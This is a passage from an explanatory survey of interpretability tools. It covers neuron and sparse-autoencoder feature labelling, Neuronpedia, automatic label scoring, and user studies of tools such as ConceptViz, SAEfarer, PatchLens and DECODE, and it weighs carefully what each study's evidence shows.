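| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations did best in every column. This method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, though here it could use only one concept per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations.

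However, SigLIP may have exaggerated Linear Explanations' lead, because that method also uses SigLIP to choose its labels. With the equal starting probability, Linear Explanations no longer had a statistically significant advantage over CLIP-Dissect for either network, but it still significantly beat the other three methods.

The last two methods in the table use large language models. Describe-and-Dissect writes a description from a neuron's strongest examples. MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test possible descriptions. MAIA took about 255 hours to label the ResNet-50 layer, compared with about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. Both language-model methods sometimes produced excellent descriptions, but the quality varied more, and many descriptions were too specific because they fitted only the strongest examples. The versions tested used GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter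 Llama model, both from 2024, so newer language models might do better.

Even the best labels had low correlations. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Workers' mistakes lowered the figures somewhat, and workers often disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer). Many neurons also don't fit a single phrase. One ResNet-50 neuron fired for both trains and invertebrates. A few transformer neurons, including one for mountain goats, were much clearer, with correlations above 0.5. In the automatic comparison, Linear Explanations did better when it could use several concepts per neuron. Its average correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.38 for the ResNet-50, with an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron, and from 0.30 to 0.35 for the transformer, with an average of 1.8.

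The study didn't include SemanticLens. SemanticLens probably shares some of the weaknesses of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA because it relies on the strongest examples. But it averages 30 examples and chooses from a fixed list of labels, which should make its results more consistent.

Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a test similar to text search. For each class in three other image collections, they found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest to the class name, then measured how well that neuron's activation distinguished images of the class from other images. With labels from Linear Explanations, the average AUC was 0.79 for the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10, 0.75 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.73 for the scenes in Places365. Labels from CLIP-Dissect gave 0.76, 0.73 and 0.73. Guessing would give 0.5, so the neurons found this way were useful detectors on average, but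 far from reliable.

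## Neuronpedia: a public dictionary of language-model features

OpenAI Microscope, a website that opened in 2020, was an early public catalogue of neurons. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes how the site used feature visualisation to picture every unit of several image networks. People could look up a unit without running any software.

Feature visualisation makes small changes to every pixel of an image, but text cannot be adjusted this way because there is no word a tiny step away from "dog". Catalogues for language models therefore rely on passages of real text, lists of words and written labels. Neuronpedia, a public website created by the engineer Johnny Lin in 2023, has entries of this kind for tens of millions of units. Most of these units are features, which here means directions learned by a sparse autoencoder.

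### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The decoder uses these strengths to rebuild x. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1 with one number per neuron. The vector eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for that feature, and b and cᵢ are constants that the autoencoder also learns. Setting negative results to zero removes weak false readings, much as the subtraction did in the pentagon example.

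Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a large number of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how badly the decoder rebuilds x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the encoder from using many features at once.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the model has just processed the word "monitor" in a report about a river. The encoder gives a strength of 4 to a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2 to a feature with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). All the other features are at zero, and so is b. Someone has named the two features "monitoring" and "rivers" after looking at the passages that activate them.

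| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monitoring", at strength 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| "Rivers", at strength 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Rebuilt activations | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Original activations | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Neuron 2 fires for both features, so its activation alone doesn't show which is present. The reconstruction loss is 0.02. A third feature would need a strength of at least 0.14 to remove this error, which would add 0.07 to the penalty if λ is 0.5, so the total loss is lower if that feature stays at zero. The penalty also makes the encoder somewhat underestimate the strength of the features that are present.

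### Splitting 512 neurons into 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders of various sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

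Many of the rest had a clear meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. One feature fired for Hebrew, although the team found no neuron with Hebrew among its strongest examples. Someone browsing only the neurons would not have learned that the model detected Hebrew.

One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the full range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when people see only the strongest examples. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

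This difference is very large, but it comes from a single rater who had helped develop the method. Bricken and colleagues also tested the labels automatically. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used it to judge which words the feature or neuron made more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Later experiments on image networks also found that people could interpret learned directions more easily than neurons, though by a smaller margin.

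The team repeated the training on a copy of the model with shuffled weights to check whether the features came only from patterns in the text. The resulting features mostly fired for a single word piece, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. This suggests that the original features reflect something the model had learned.

When the team replaced the layer's activations with versions rebuilt from the 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the share of the model they understand, since some features have no clear meaning and many rare features may account for the remainder.

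The feature browser published with the results covers 90 sets of features. For each feature, it shows the passages that activate the feature and the words the feature makes more likely. Neuronpedia later adopted much the same layout.

### From a game to a research tool

Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that Neuronpedia opened in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It soon became a role-playing game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations that a language model scored.

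Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons were mostly poor, so they were easy to beat. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and rebuilt the site for researchers studying sparse autoencoders. Lin released the site's code in March 2025, so anyone can now run a private copy with their own model.

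### Reading an entry

One Neuronpedia entry describes feature 11909 in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta. The feature belongs to Llama Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and is one of 32,768 for that layer. GPT-4o-mini labeled it "phrases related to monitoring and reporting progress on proposals or developments".

An entry usually shows the passages that activated the feature most strongly and highlights the word pieces on which it fired. A histogram shows how often the feature fired at each strength. This is useful because the top passages show only the strongest activations, and most activations may be weak.

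The entry also gives the feature's density, the share of word pieces on which it fires at all. The site measured a density of 0.288% for feature 11909, using 24,576 passages of 128 word pieces each. That is about 3.1 million word pieces, so the feature fired roughly 9,000 times. A list of top passages shows only a tiny fraction of these.

Next come the promoted and suppressed words. To find them, software takes the feature's direction d and calculates

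effect on word j = uⱼ·d

where uⱼ is the set of weights that the model uses to score word j as the next word. Feature 11909 most strongly promotes "monitor" (0.59), "monitoring" (0.58), "follow" (0.56) and "watch" (0.55). The words it suppresses most are fragments such as "olith" and "uat", at −0.15, which are probably noise.

The promoted words suggest a slightly different reading from the label. Besides passages about monitoring, the feature may fire in phrases such as "we will continue to", where "monitor" is a likely next word. Readers could check this by typing such phrases into the entry's test field, which runs the model and shows where the feature fires.

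Promoted words are less useful in early layers because the calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output. On Neuronpedia, a feature in layer 8 of the same model is labelled "references to traditional musical instruments". Its promoted words include "REAM", "ists" and "Jared", all at about 0.15, which is no stronger than the apparent noise in the other entry. The label could still be correct, since later layers may use the feature in ways that the calculation misses.

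The entry also lists the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to this one's. Readers need this list because a larger autoencoder can split one feature into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same small model and looked for features that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They found one in the autoencoder with 512 features, three in the one with 4,096, and many more in the one with 16,384.

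Two of the three were easy to explain, since one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. The third looked like a mistake until the team noticed that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text. A larger dictionary can reveal real distinctions, but it also splits one idea across many entries. In another of the team's dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, so an entry's label can be accurate and still describe only a small part of how the model represents something.

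Finally, a user can steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + s·d

The user chooses the strength s. If steering with feature 11909 made the model write about keeping watch on things, that would show that the direction can affect the output, which a list of passages can't show. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar test by fixing features at a high strength, and the resulting text matched their interpretations. Such tests don't show that a feature has the same effect at the much lower strengths that occur naturally.

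### Two kinds of search

By late 2026, Neuronpedia let users search over 50 million features and other directions. It held more than five terabytes of data and listed about 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025. They ranged from GPT-2 Small to recent models such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. All of them have publicly available weights, because only the developer of a closed model can record its activations.

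The first kind of search compares the user's query with the labels. A search for "keeping an eye on progress" could find feature 11909 even though its label doesn't contain those words. Users can limit the results to one model or one collection of autoencoders, as on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page. Like SemanticLens, this search depends on how well the entries describe the features, so a feature with a bad label will be hard to find. Tools such as ConceptViz add ways to check the results.

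The second kind runs a passage through the model and lists the features that fire most strongly. It works like the 2018 semantic dictionary, but shows learned features for a word piece instead of channels for a position in a photograph. The ranking doesn't depend on the labels, so users can find a feature even if its label is wrong, though they still have to work out what it means.

The site also hosts methods that don't use a list of features, including natural language autoencoders, which write a new explanation for each activation vector.

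### Writing and scoring labels automatically

At 3.6 minutes per label, a person would need about 3 million hours to label 50 million features, so language models write almost all the labels. In one of Neuronpedia's methods, the labelling model receives 24 word pieces around each of the feature's strongest activations, the word piece where the activation peaked, and the ten words the feature promotes most. It then writes a short phrase, such as "browser developer tools" for a feature that fired in "React DevTools Profiler".

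Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe a more careful method. The team, at the research organisation Transluce, applied it to all 458,752 neurons in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for chat. Activations in this model can be negative, so each neuron got separate labels for its most positive and most negative activations. The method works as follows:

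1. Find the passages where the neuron's activation is most extreme.
2. Show 10 to 20 of them to a language model, with the relevant word pieces highlighted, and have it write a label. Repeat this 25 times with different selections.
3. Give each label to a second model, the simulator, which uses it to predict the neuron's activation on every word piece of 25 new passages. Twenty of these are passages that activate the neuron strongly, and five are random.
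4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and keep the label with the highest score.

Attempts to label the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, a label about technical information scored 0.01, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A system that wrote only one label could easily have ended up with one of the low-scoring ones.

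Labelling costs little. Choi and colleagues spent about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 in total. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open pipeline for labelling the features of sparse autoencoders, with five new ways to score the labels. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

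### Machine labels compared with human ones

Choi and colleagues also compared their labels with a person's. Four people tried labelling neurons, and the highest scorer, a member of the team, then labelled 100 random neurons. This person could see the simulator's scores and revise each label, and wrote about three versions per neuron.

| Simulator | Machine labels | Human labels | Neurons where the machine label scored higher |
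|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for this task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| General-purpose model | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The specialised simulator was trained on machine-written labels, which may have made it better at using them. The second row avoids that problem, and the machine still had a small but statistically significant lead. However, it made 25 attempts per neuron, while the person made about three. So machine labels can be about as good as a person's quick attempts.

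Neither kind was very good in absolute terms. A label with a correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in activation, and one with a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14%. Both scores are still far above the 0.151 average that OpenAI reported in 2023 for GPT-4's labels of GPT-2's neurons, though the models and passages were different.

The scoring method also misses much of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 for "Tuesday" and at 4 for prices. All 20 of the strongest passages will mention Tuesday, and the five random ones may well contain no prices, so the label "Tuesday" could get a nearly perfect score. Bricken and colleagues raised this objection to OpenAI's original method and tested their own labels on examples from the whole range of activations.

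### When the pattern fails elsewhere

Bolukbasi and colleagues called a related problem the interpretability illusion. A neuron's top examples can suggest a clear pattern that disappears in a different collection of text, as happened with neuron 221 in BERT. A high score on new passages from the same collection does not rule this out.

Neuronpedia's readers can fall for the same illusion. The passages for Llama Scope's features come from SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, so someone who uses the labels to study chatbot conversations is applying them to a different kind of text. Choi and colleagues reduced this risk by combining web pages with a million chatbot conversations, but no collection covers all the text a model may be given. The test field on each entry is a better safeguard if people use it to look for counterexamples as well as confirmation.

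Labels for rare features have even less supporting evidence. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia labels one feature "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". Its density is 0.001%, which means it activates on about 30 word pieces in a sample of 3.1 million. The label has no score.

Different models can also label the same feature differently. Neuronpedia gives three labels for one feature of Gemma 2 2B: "references to specific individuals or characters in narratives", "that start with capitalized letters" and "names or identifiers". All three fit a feature that fires on names, but only the second implies that it would also fire on the first word of an ordinary sentence. Neuronpedia labels another feature both as "Technical articles" and as mentions of large language models. A search for either label would find the feature, but only one may describe what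 it detects.

Sometimes the labelling model fails to produce a usable label. Neuronpedia's recent explanations include one for a feature of Gemma 3 27B that is hundreds of words long, because the model wrote out its reasoning about what the label should be and never reached an answer. Readers will spot this failure immediately, but a short, plausible label can be wrong without any visible sign.

### Several labels for one neuron

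A single label can't describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each neuron several labels. A language model first writes broad explanations of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, then breaks these explanations into separate conditions. Software groups conditions with similar wording, and each group becomes one meaning. A language model then rewrites each meaning up to five times, using a simulator's scores as feedback.

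The team tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings each in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer.

These counts probably exaggerate how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. One Llama neuron has six meanings, but all of them concern programming, and two are the "#" that starts a comment and the beginning of a comment line. Another has separate meanings for the town name "Rolla", towns with notable institutions and any town in the world, which are narrower and broader versions of the same idea. The team also chose the neurons that fired most often, which may have more meanings than typical ones.

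The improvement from rewriting is also uncertain, because the system tries up to 40 versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, which favours versions that happen to suit the test passages. When Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 labels this way and retested it on fresh passages, its score changed by 0.04 on average, usually downwards. This change is nearly as large as the smallest gains that Liu and colleagues report.

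### Neurons return to the catalogue

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret, a view that several researchers challenged in late 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, some about a password-cracking tool and others about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Transluce's label for the neuron doesn't mention "John".

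In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that some neurons look polysemantic only because their labels describe their inputs but not their effects. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some passages and an unrelated one in others, so a single fixed label could be misleading.

The interpretability company Goodfire has also shifted its emphasis from sparse autoencoders to neurons. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* introduced a chat interface built on a sparse autoencoder. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*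 (testingthewaters, 2026) cites this figure but responds that interpretability is meant to anticipate how models behave in unfamiliar situations, so the results depend on which texts researchers test.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that GoogLeNet's confusing neurons came mostly from flaws in its design, and that ordinary improvements to the design make at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that people could predict how units respond in newer image networks no better than in GoogLeNet. However, that study sampled units from many layers and judged them only by the images that activated them.

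Neuronpedia has also started adding neurons again. In November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced entries for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. The same update added *ICA Lens*, which finds meaningful directions by searching for those that fire selectively, without training a sparse autoencoder. Readers can now compare neurons with learned features on the same site.

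## ConceptViz and SAEfarer: tools for searching and checking features

A Neuronpedia entry describes one feature, but people often start with a concept and want to know which features represent it, and in which layer. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for this kind of search. It uses Neuronpedia's labels and example passages for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in total.

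### From a typed word to a layer

The user types a concept, such as "plant", and software compares it with the labels, as Neuronpedia's search does. GPT-4o suggests more precise wording, which helps with a word like "interest" that can mean a hobby or a bank rate.

ConceptViz then recommends a layer. It lists the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose labels best match the query. For each list, it ranks the layers by how many of the features they contain. A layer's final score is its average rank across the three lists. For example, a layer that ranks first, second and third has an average of 2, so it beats a layer that ranks fourth, third and first, which has an average of 2.67.

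This ranking favours layers with many matching labels, which may not be the layers where the concept matters most. For example, one layer could divide plants among twenty narrow features, while another has a single feature that responds to all plants. The ranking would probably recommend the first layer, even if the user wants the feature in the second.

### A map made from labels

After choosing a layer, the user sees its features on a map made with UMAP, with a red pin marking the query. The software groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user zooms in, and names each cluster with words that are common in its features' labels.

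ConceptViz computes this map entirely from the text of the labels. If a feature responds to garden plants but is labeled "industrial facilities", it will appear among features about factories. Two features with nearly identical labels will appear side by side even if their directions in the model are unrelated. The map therefore reproduces any errors in the labels, in addition to having the usual faults of flat maps.

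Users can easily forget this. In one of the team's examples, a user studied feature 6610, labelled "references to superhero characters and their narratives", and asked ConceptViz for other features that fire on names such as "Superman" and "Batman". Several of them were in clusters called "technical", "medical" and "scientific", which the user took as a sign that they weren't about superheroes. But the clusters show only that the features' labels don't mention superheroes. The user got more convincing evidence by opening one of these features and finding that the passages that activated it most strongly had little in common.

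The map in *Concept Explorer*, a later system, probably contains this kind of error. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, used the system to arrange 36,864 features of the small language model SmolLM2 by the similarity of their labels, with several levels of zoom. GPT-5 mini wrote the labels from passages in which double angle brackets marked the words that activated the feature. One label describes "short interface/command tokens highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and several others mention the brackets. The labelling model seems to have treated the researchers' marks as part of the text. The map places these features with programming symbols and menu icons, but some may belong elsewhere.

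*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses labels only to choose which features to show. The system starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and retrieves the features whose labels have a similarity above 0.5 to a concept. It then arranges these features on a map by their directions in the model. A wrong label can add an irrelevant feature or leave out a relevant one, but it doesn't affect where a feature appears on the map.

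Next to the UMAP map, the system shows a graph made with a method called ball mapper. The method covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. Suppose four features lie along a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each ball has a radius of 1. A ball centred at 1 contains the first three features, and a ball centred at 3 contains the last two. The graph links them because both contain the feature at 2. A missing link means that two balls share no features at the given radius, whereas a gap on a UMAP map has no such definite meaning.

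On one of these graphs, a node between food and animals contained features for sugar, honey and bees. A search for "fox" repeatedly returned features labelled as Fox News, whose nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves. Yan and colleagues see this as evidence that similar meanings stay close together across layers. Alternatively, the Fox News labels may be too narrow, and the features may respond to the word "fox" in general. Running the model on passages about the animal would help to test this. The team report no user study and acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the labels.

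### The "plant" feature

In Li and colleagues' main example, a user found a problem with a feature's label. The user searched for "plant", chose layer 4, and opened feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The words the feature promotes include "plant", "plants" and "planted", which fits the label.

ConceptViz also has a plot for checking a label against the passages that activate the feature. Each point is a passage, placed vertically by how strongly it activates the feature and horizontally by how similar its text is to the label, both relative to the other passages. If the label is good, the points should lie near a diagonal, because the passages that best match the label should activate the feature most.

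Here is an invented example with five passages, where rank 1 is the highest.

| Passage | Activation rank | Similarity rank | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato plants in a greenhouse | 1 | 2 | The label fits |
| Job losses at a car plant | 2 | 5 | The label misses something |
| Planting bulbs in autumn | 3 | 3 | The label fits |
| A letter that mentions a pot plant once | 4 | 4 | The label fits |
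| Ferns and mosses, without the word "plant" | 5 | 1 | The label is too broad |

In the plot for feature 983, one passage that used "plant" to mean a factory activated the feature strongly but had little similarity to the label. The user concluded that the feature mainly tracks the word "plant" and also links it to vegetation.

The plot helps people find passages that don't fit the label, but it can also make a good label look bad. If every passage is about plants, the software still ranks them from most to least similar, and small differences in wording could scatter the points. The similarity score also covers the whole passage, so a report on a football match that mentions a plant once will seem to contradict the label. A feature that fires on capital letters may have an accurate label that resembles none of its passages.

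The user then confirmed that the feature fired on new text containing the word "plant". To tell whether the feature responds to the word or to its meaning, the user would also have needed to test passages about ferns or oaks that never use the word.

Finally, the user steered the model as it continued a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. Raising the feature made the model write more about plants, and lowering it made the model write more about the surroundings and the narrator's feelings. However, this prompt is a poor test of whether the feature also represents factories, because almost any continuation would be about vegetation. A sentence about a car manufacturer would have been more informative.

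### What the twelve students rated

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. All knew something about sparse autoencoders, and three had worked on explaining AI systems.

After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent 20 minutes exploring a concept of their choice, with the goal of finding and checking at least one feature. They finished with a questionnaire and an interview.

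The students rated ten statements from 1 to 5. The average was lowest, at 4.33, for how easy the system was to learn, and highest, at 4.67, for how well it supported the whole process and whether they would use it again. No rating was below 3.

They also had some complaints. One student found that features related to the query weren't clearly separated from unrelated ones on the map, and another wanted smoother colour changes between clusters. A third wanted the system to recommend more explanations and typical passages automatically. Steering sometimes took several attempts before it showed anything useful.

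These results are evidence that people could operate the system and liked it, but they provide little evidence about whether people understood the features correctly. A student who decided that feature 983 responds only to vegetation could be just as satisfied as one who noticed the factory. Two of the statements were about whether ConceptViz helped with understanding, but a student's own rating isn't enough to determine whether it did.

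The study had no comparison tool, so the students might have done just as well with Neuronpedia's ordinary search. It also had no ground truth, and Li and colleagues report no accuracy score for the "negative emotions" task. Such a score would be hard to define because several features for fear, grief or anger could be reasonable answers.

A better measure would be prediction, as in the experiments on feature visualisation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses such a test, called forward simulation, in which people predict an AI system's decisions without seeing them. For ConceptViz, students could predict which new passages, including some about factories, will activate a feature. Their predictions could then be checked against the actual activations.

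### SAEfarer: starting from a classifier's mistakes

ConceptViz requires the user to think of a concept first. SAEfarer, which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) introduced in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, starts from a classifier's predictions and errors. Their main example is a version of BERT that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. A sparse autoencoder describes each word piece with 8 of 6,144 features.

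The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, such as "business" and "science and technology". For each feature, SAEfarer calculates what percentage of the articles that activate it have that combination of labels, then ranks the features by this percentage. The user can also rank them by how often the classifier makes any kind of mistake.

Suppose a user wants to know why the classifier mistakes technology news for business news.

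| Feature fires on | Articles | Articles with this mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of software companies | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Space missions | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| The name of a small town | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The feature for software profits is the most useful of these invented examples, but the one for the town name ranks first because of a single article. SAEfarer also shows how often each feature fires, so users can discount very rare ones.

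Another weakness of the rankings is that they treat weak and strong activations alike. In the real data, one feature's strongest activations were all on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones were on text about international conflict more generally. Another feature fired strongly on the Space Shuttle and weakly on the verb "shuttled". An article can therefore count towards a feature even if it has little to do with the feature's apparent meaning.

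Kerrigan and colleagues also note that the rankings show correlation, not causation. Many misclassified articles could mention software profits even though the classifier relies on something else in them.

Five PhD students who studied interpretability or explainability tried SAEfarer. They first answered practice questions, which let the researchers check that the students could read the charts, and then spent 30 minutes freely exploring the news classifier. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, they gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good".

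The interviews are more informative than the score. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activation, and students often wanted to read the whole article. Without the full text, they couldn't tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the dataset had the wrong label. They also had trouble reproducing activations, because a feature may depend on words outside the excerpt. Most wanted to see every feature that fires on a given text, which a semantic dictionary shows. One student thought the tool was nice but would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

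Like the ConceptViz study, the SAEfarer study had no comparison tool. The students' exploration also had no right answers, so the study can't show whether they learned why the classifier makes mistakes. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict which new articles the classifier will get wrong, with and without SAEfarer.

### Feeling informed and being right

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings with their knowledge. PatchLens translates each layer's activations into the words they come closest to predicting, rather than providing a dictionary of features. It also lets users copy activations from one prompt to another to see how the answer changes. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people without formal training in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive tutorial on how language models work. Everyone then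 took a 13-question test.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57% | 67% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand (0 to 10, median) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

PatchLens users found their tool less demanding and experimented much more, but they answered fewer questions correctly, scoring 1.22 points lower on average. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher. So the study doesn't show that people learned less with PatchLens, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens very unlikely. If the researchers had collected only ratings and prompts, people would have seemed to learn more with PatchLens.

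Within each group, people who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher on the test (the correlations were 0.44 and 0.52), but self-ratings were a poor guide to which tool had taught more. The test covered general facts about language models, so it may have missed what people learned about particular prompts.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested an interface that uses directions in a model's activations to predict a chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with the user). Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Those who saw the predictions trusted the chatbot more than those who used an ordinary chat interface, but they didn't revise their instructions differently.

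People's own expectations were wrong for 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse, when judged against the model's activations. The interface's predictions come from the same activations, so "wrong" here means that people disagreed with the interface's measure. Greater trust is a benefit only if that measure matches how the chatbot behaves.

### Using features to fix wrong answers

A debugging tool can be judged more objectively, by whether it improves the model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which of an image classifier's concepts were spurious. Removing those concepts and retraining the classifier can test the students' judgement.

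In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) debugged individual answers from LLaVA-Next-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Their interface lists the learned features that fire in the parts of an image the model attends to, and lets the user switch them off. Given a photograph of an elderly person standing with a walking frame, the model answered that the person was sitting. Features related to chairs and sitting were active, and when the team switched them off, the answer changed to "standing".

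However, removing features for "sitting" might make the model say "standing" about almost anyone. The team could have checked this by removing the same features for photographs of people who were sitting. They also knew the correct answer before choosing what to remove, and they solved all three of their examples themselves. The study shows that the interface can help its designers explain an error, but not how often other people would find the right cause.

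### Experts checking a whole layer of labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, argue that ConceptViz and Neuronpedia work well for people who already have a concept or prompt in mind, but offer little help in finding bad labels among thousands. Their system is for checking a whole layer. It shows passages from across a feature's activation range, along with labels from three language models and automatic scores for each label. The user decides whether the labels fit and, if not, whether the problem is the labels or the feature itself.

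Three experts each spent about two hours on the same 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Each made 138 to 168 judgements by hand, and a classifier extended these to the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. Most of the others seemed to fire on passages with no common pattern, so better labelling wouldn't help.

The experts also found faults by comparing pairs of similar features. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another fired on "state". The second feature's label was accurate, but neither entry alone would show that the first feature had an arbitrary gap at "state".

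Unlike the ConceptViz and SAEfarer studies, this one compared people's judgements with a reference. One of the researchers made the reference with help from Claude Opus 4.8, spending about eight hours classifying the 233 features that at least one expert had fully classified by hand. The score below is the average F1 over five categories, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Source of the judgements | Score |
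|---|---|
| Automatic label scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's guesses | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's own judgements only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's guesses only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

People's judgements therefore helped for the features they looked at themselves, but the classifier didn't extend those judgements reliably to other features. The 45% to 51% figure is quite uncertain as a result, since nearly all of it comes from the classifier. The combined score doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because each feature in the reference set had a hand judgement from at least one expert, and very few features in the layer do.

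The experts were most useful for finding features with no clear pattern. They identified 67% to 87% of these, including the classifier's guesses, while the automatic scores identified 10% and rated most of the rest as well explained. The reference reflects one researcher's understanding of the categories, so it isn't an independent ground truth.

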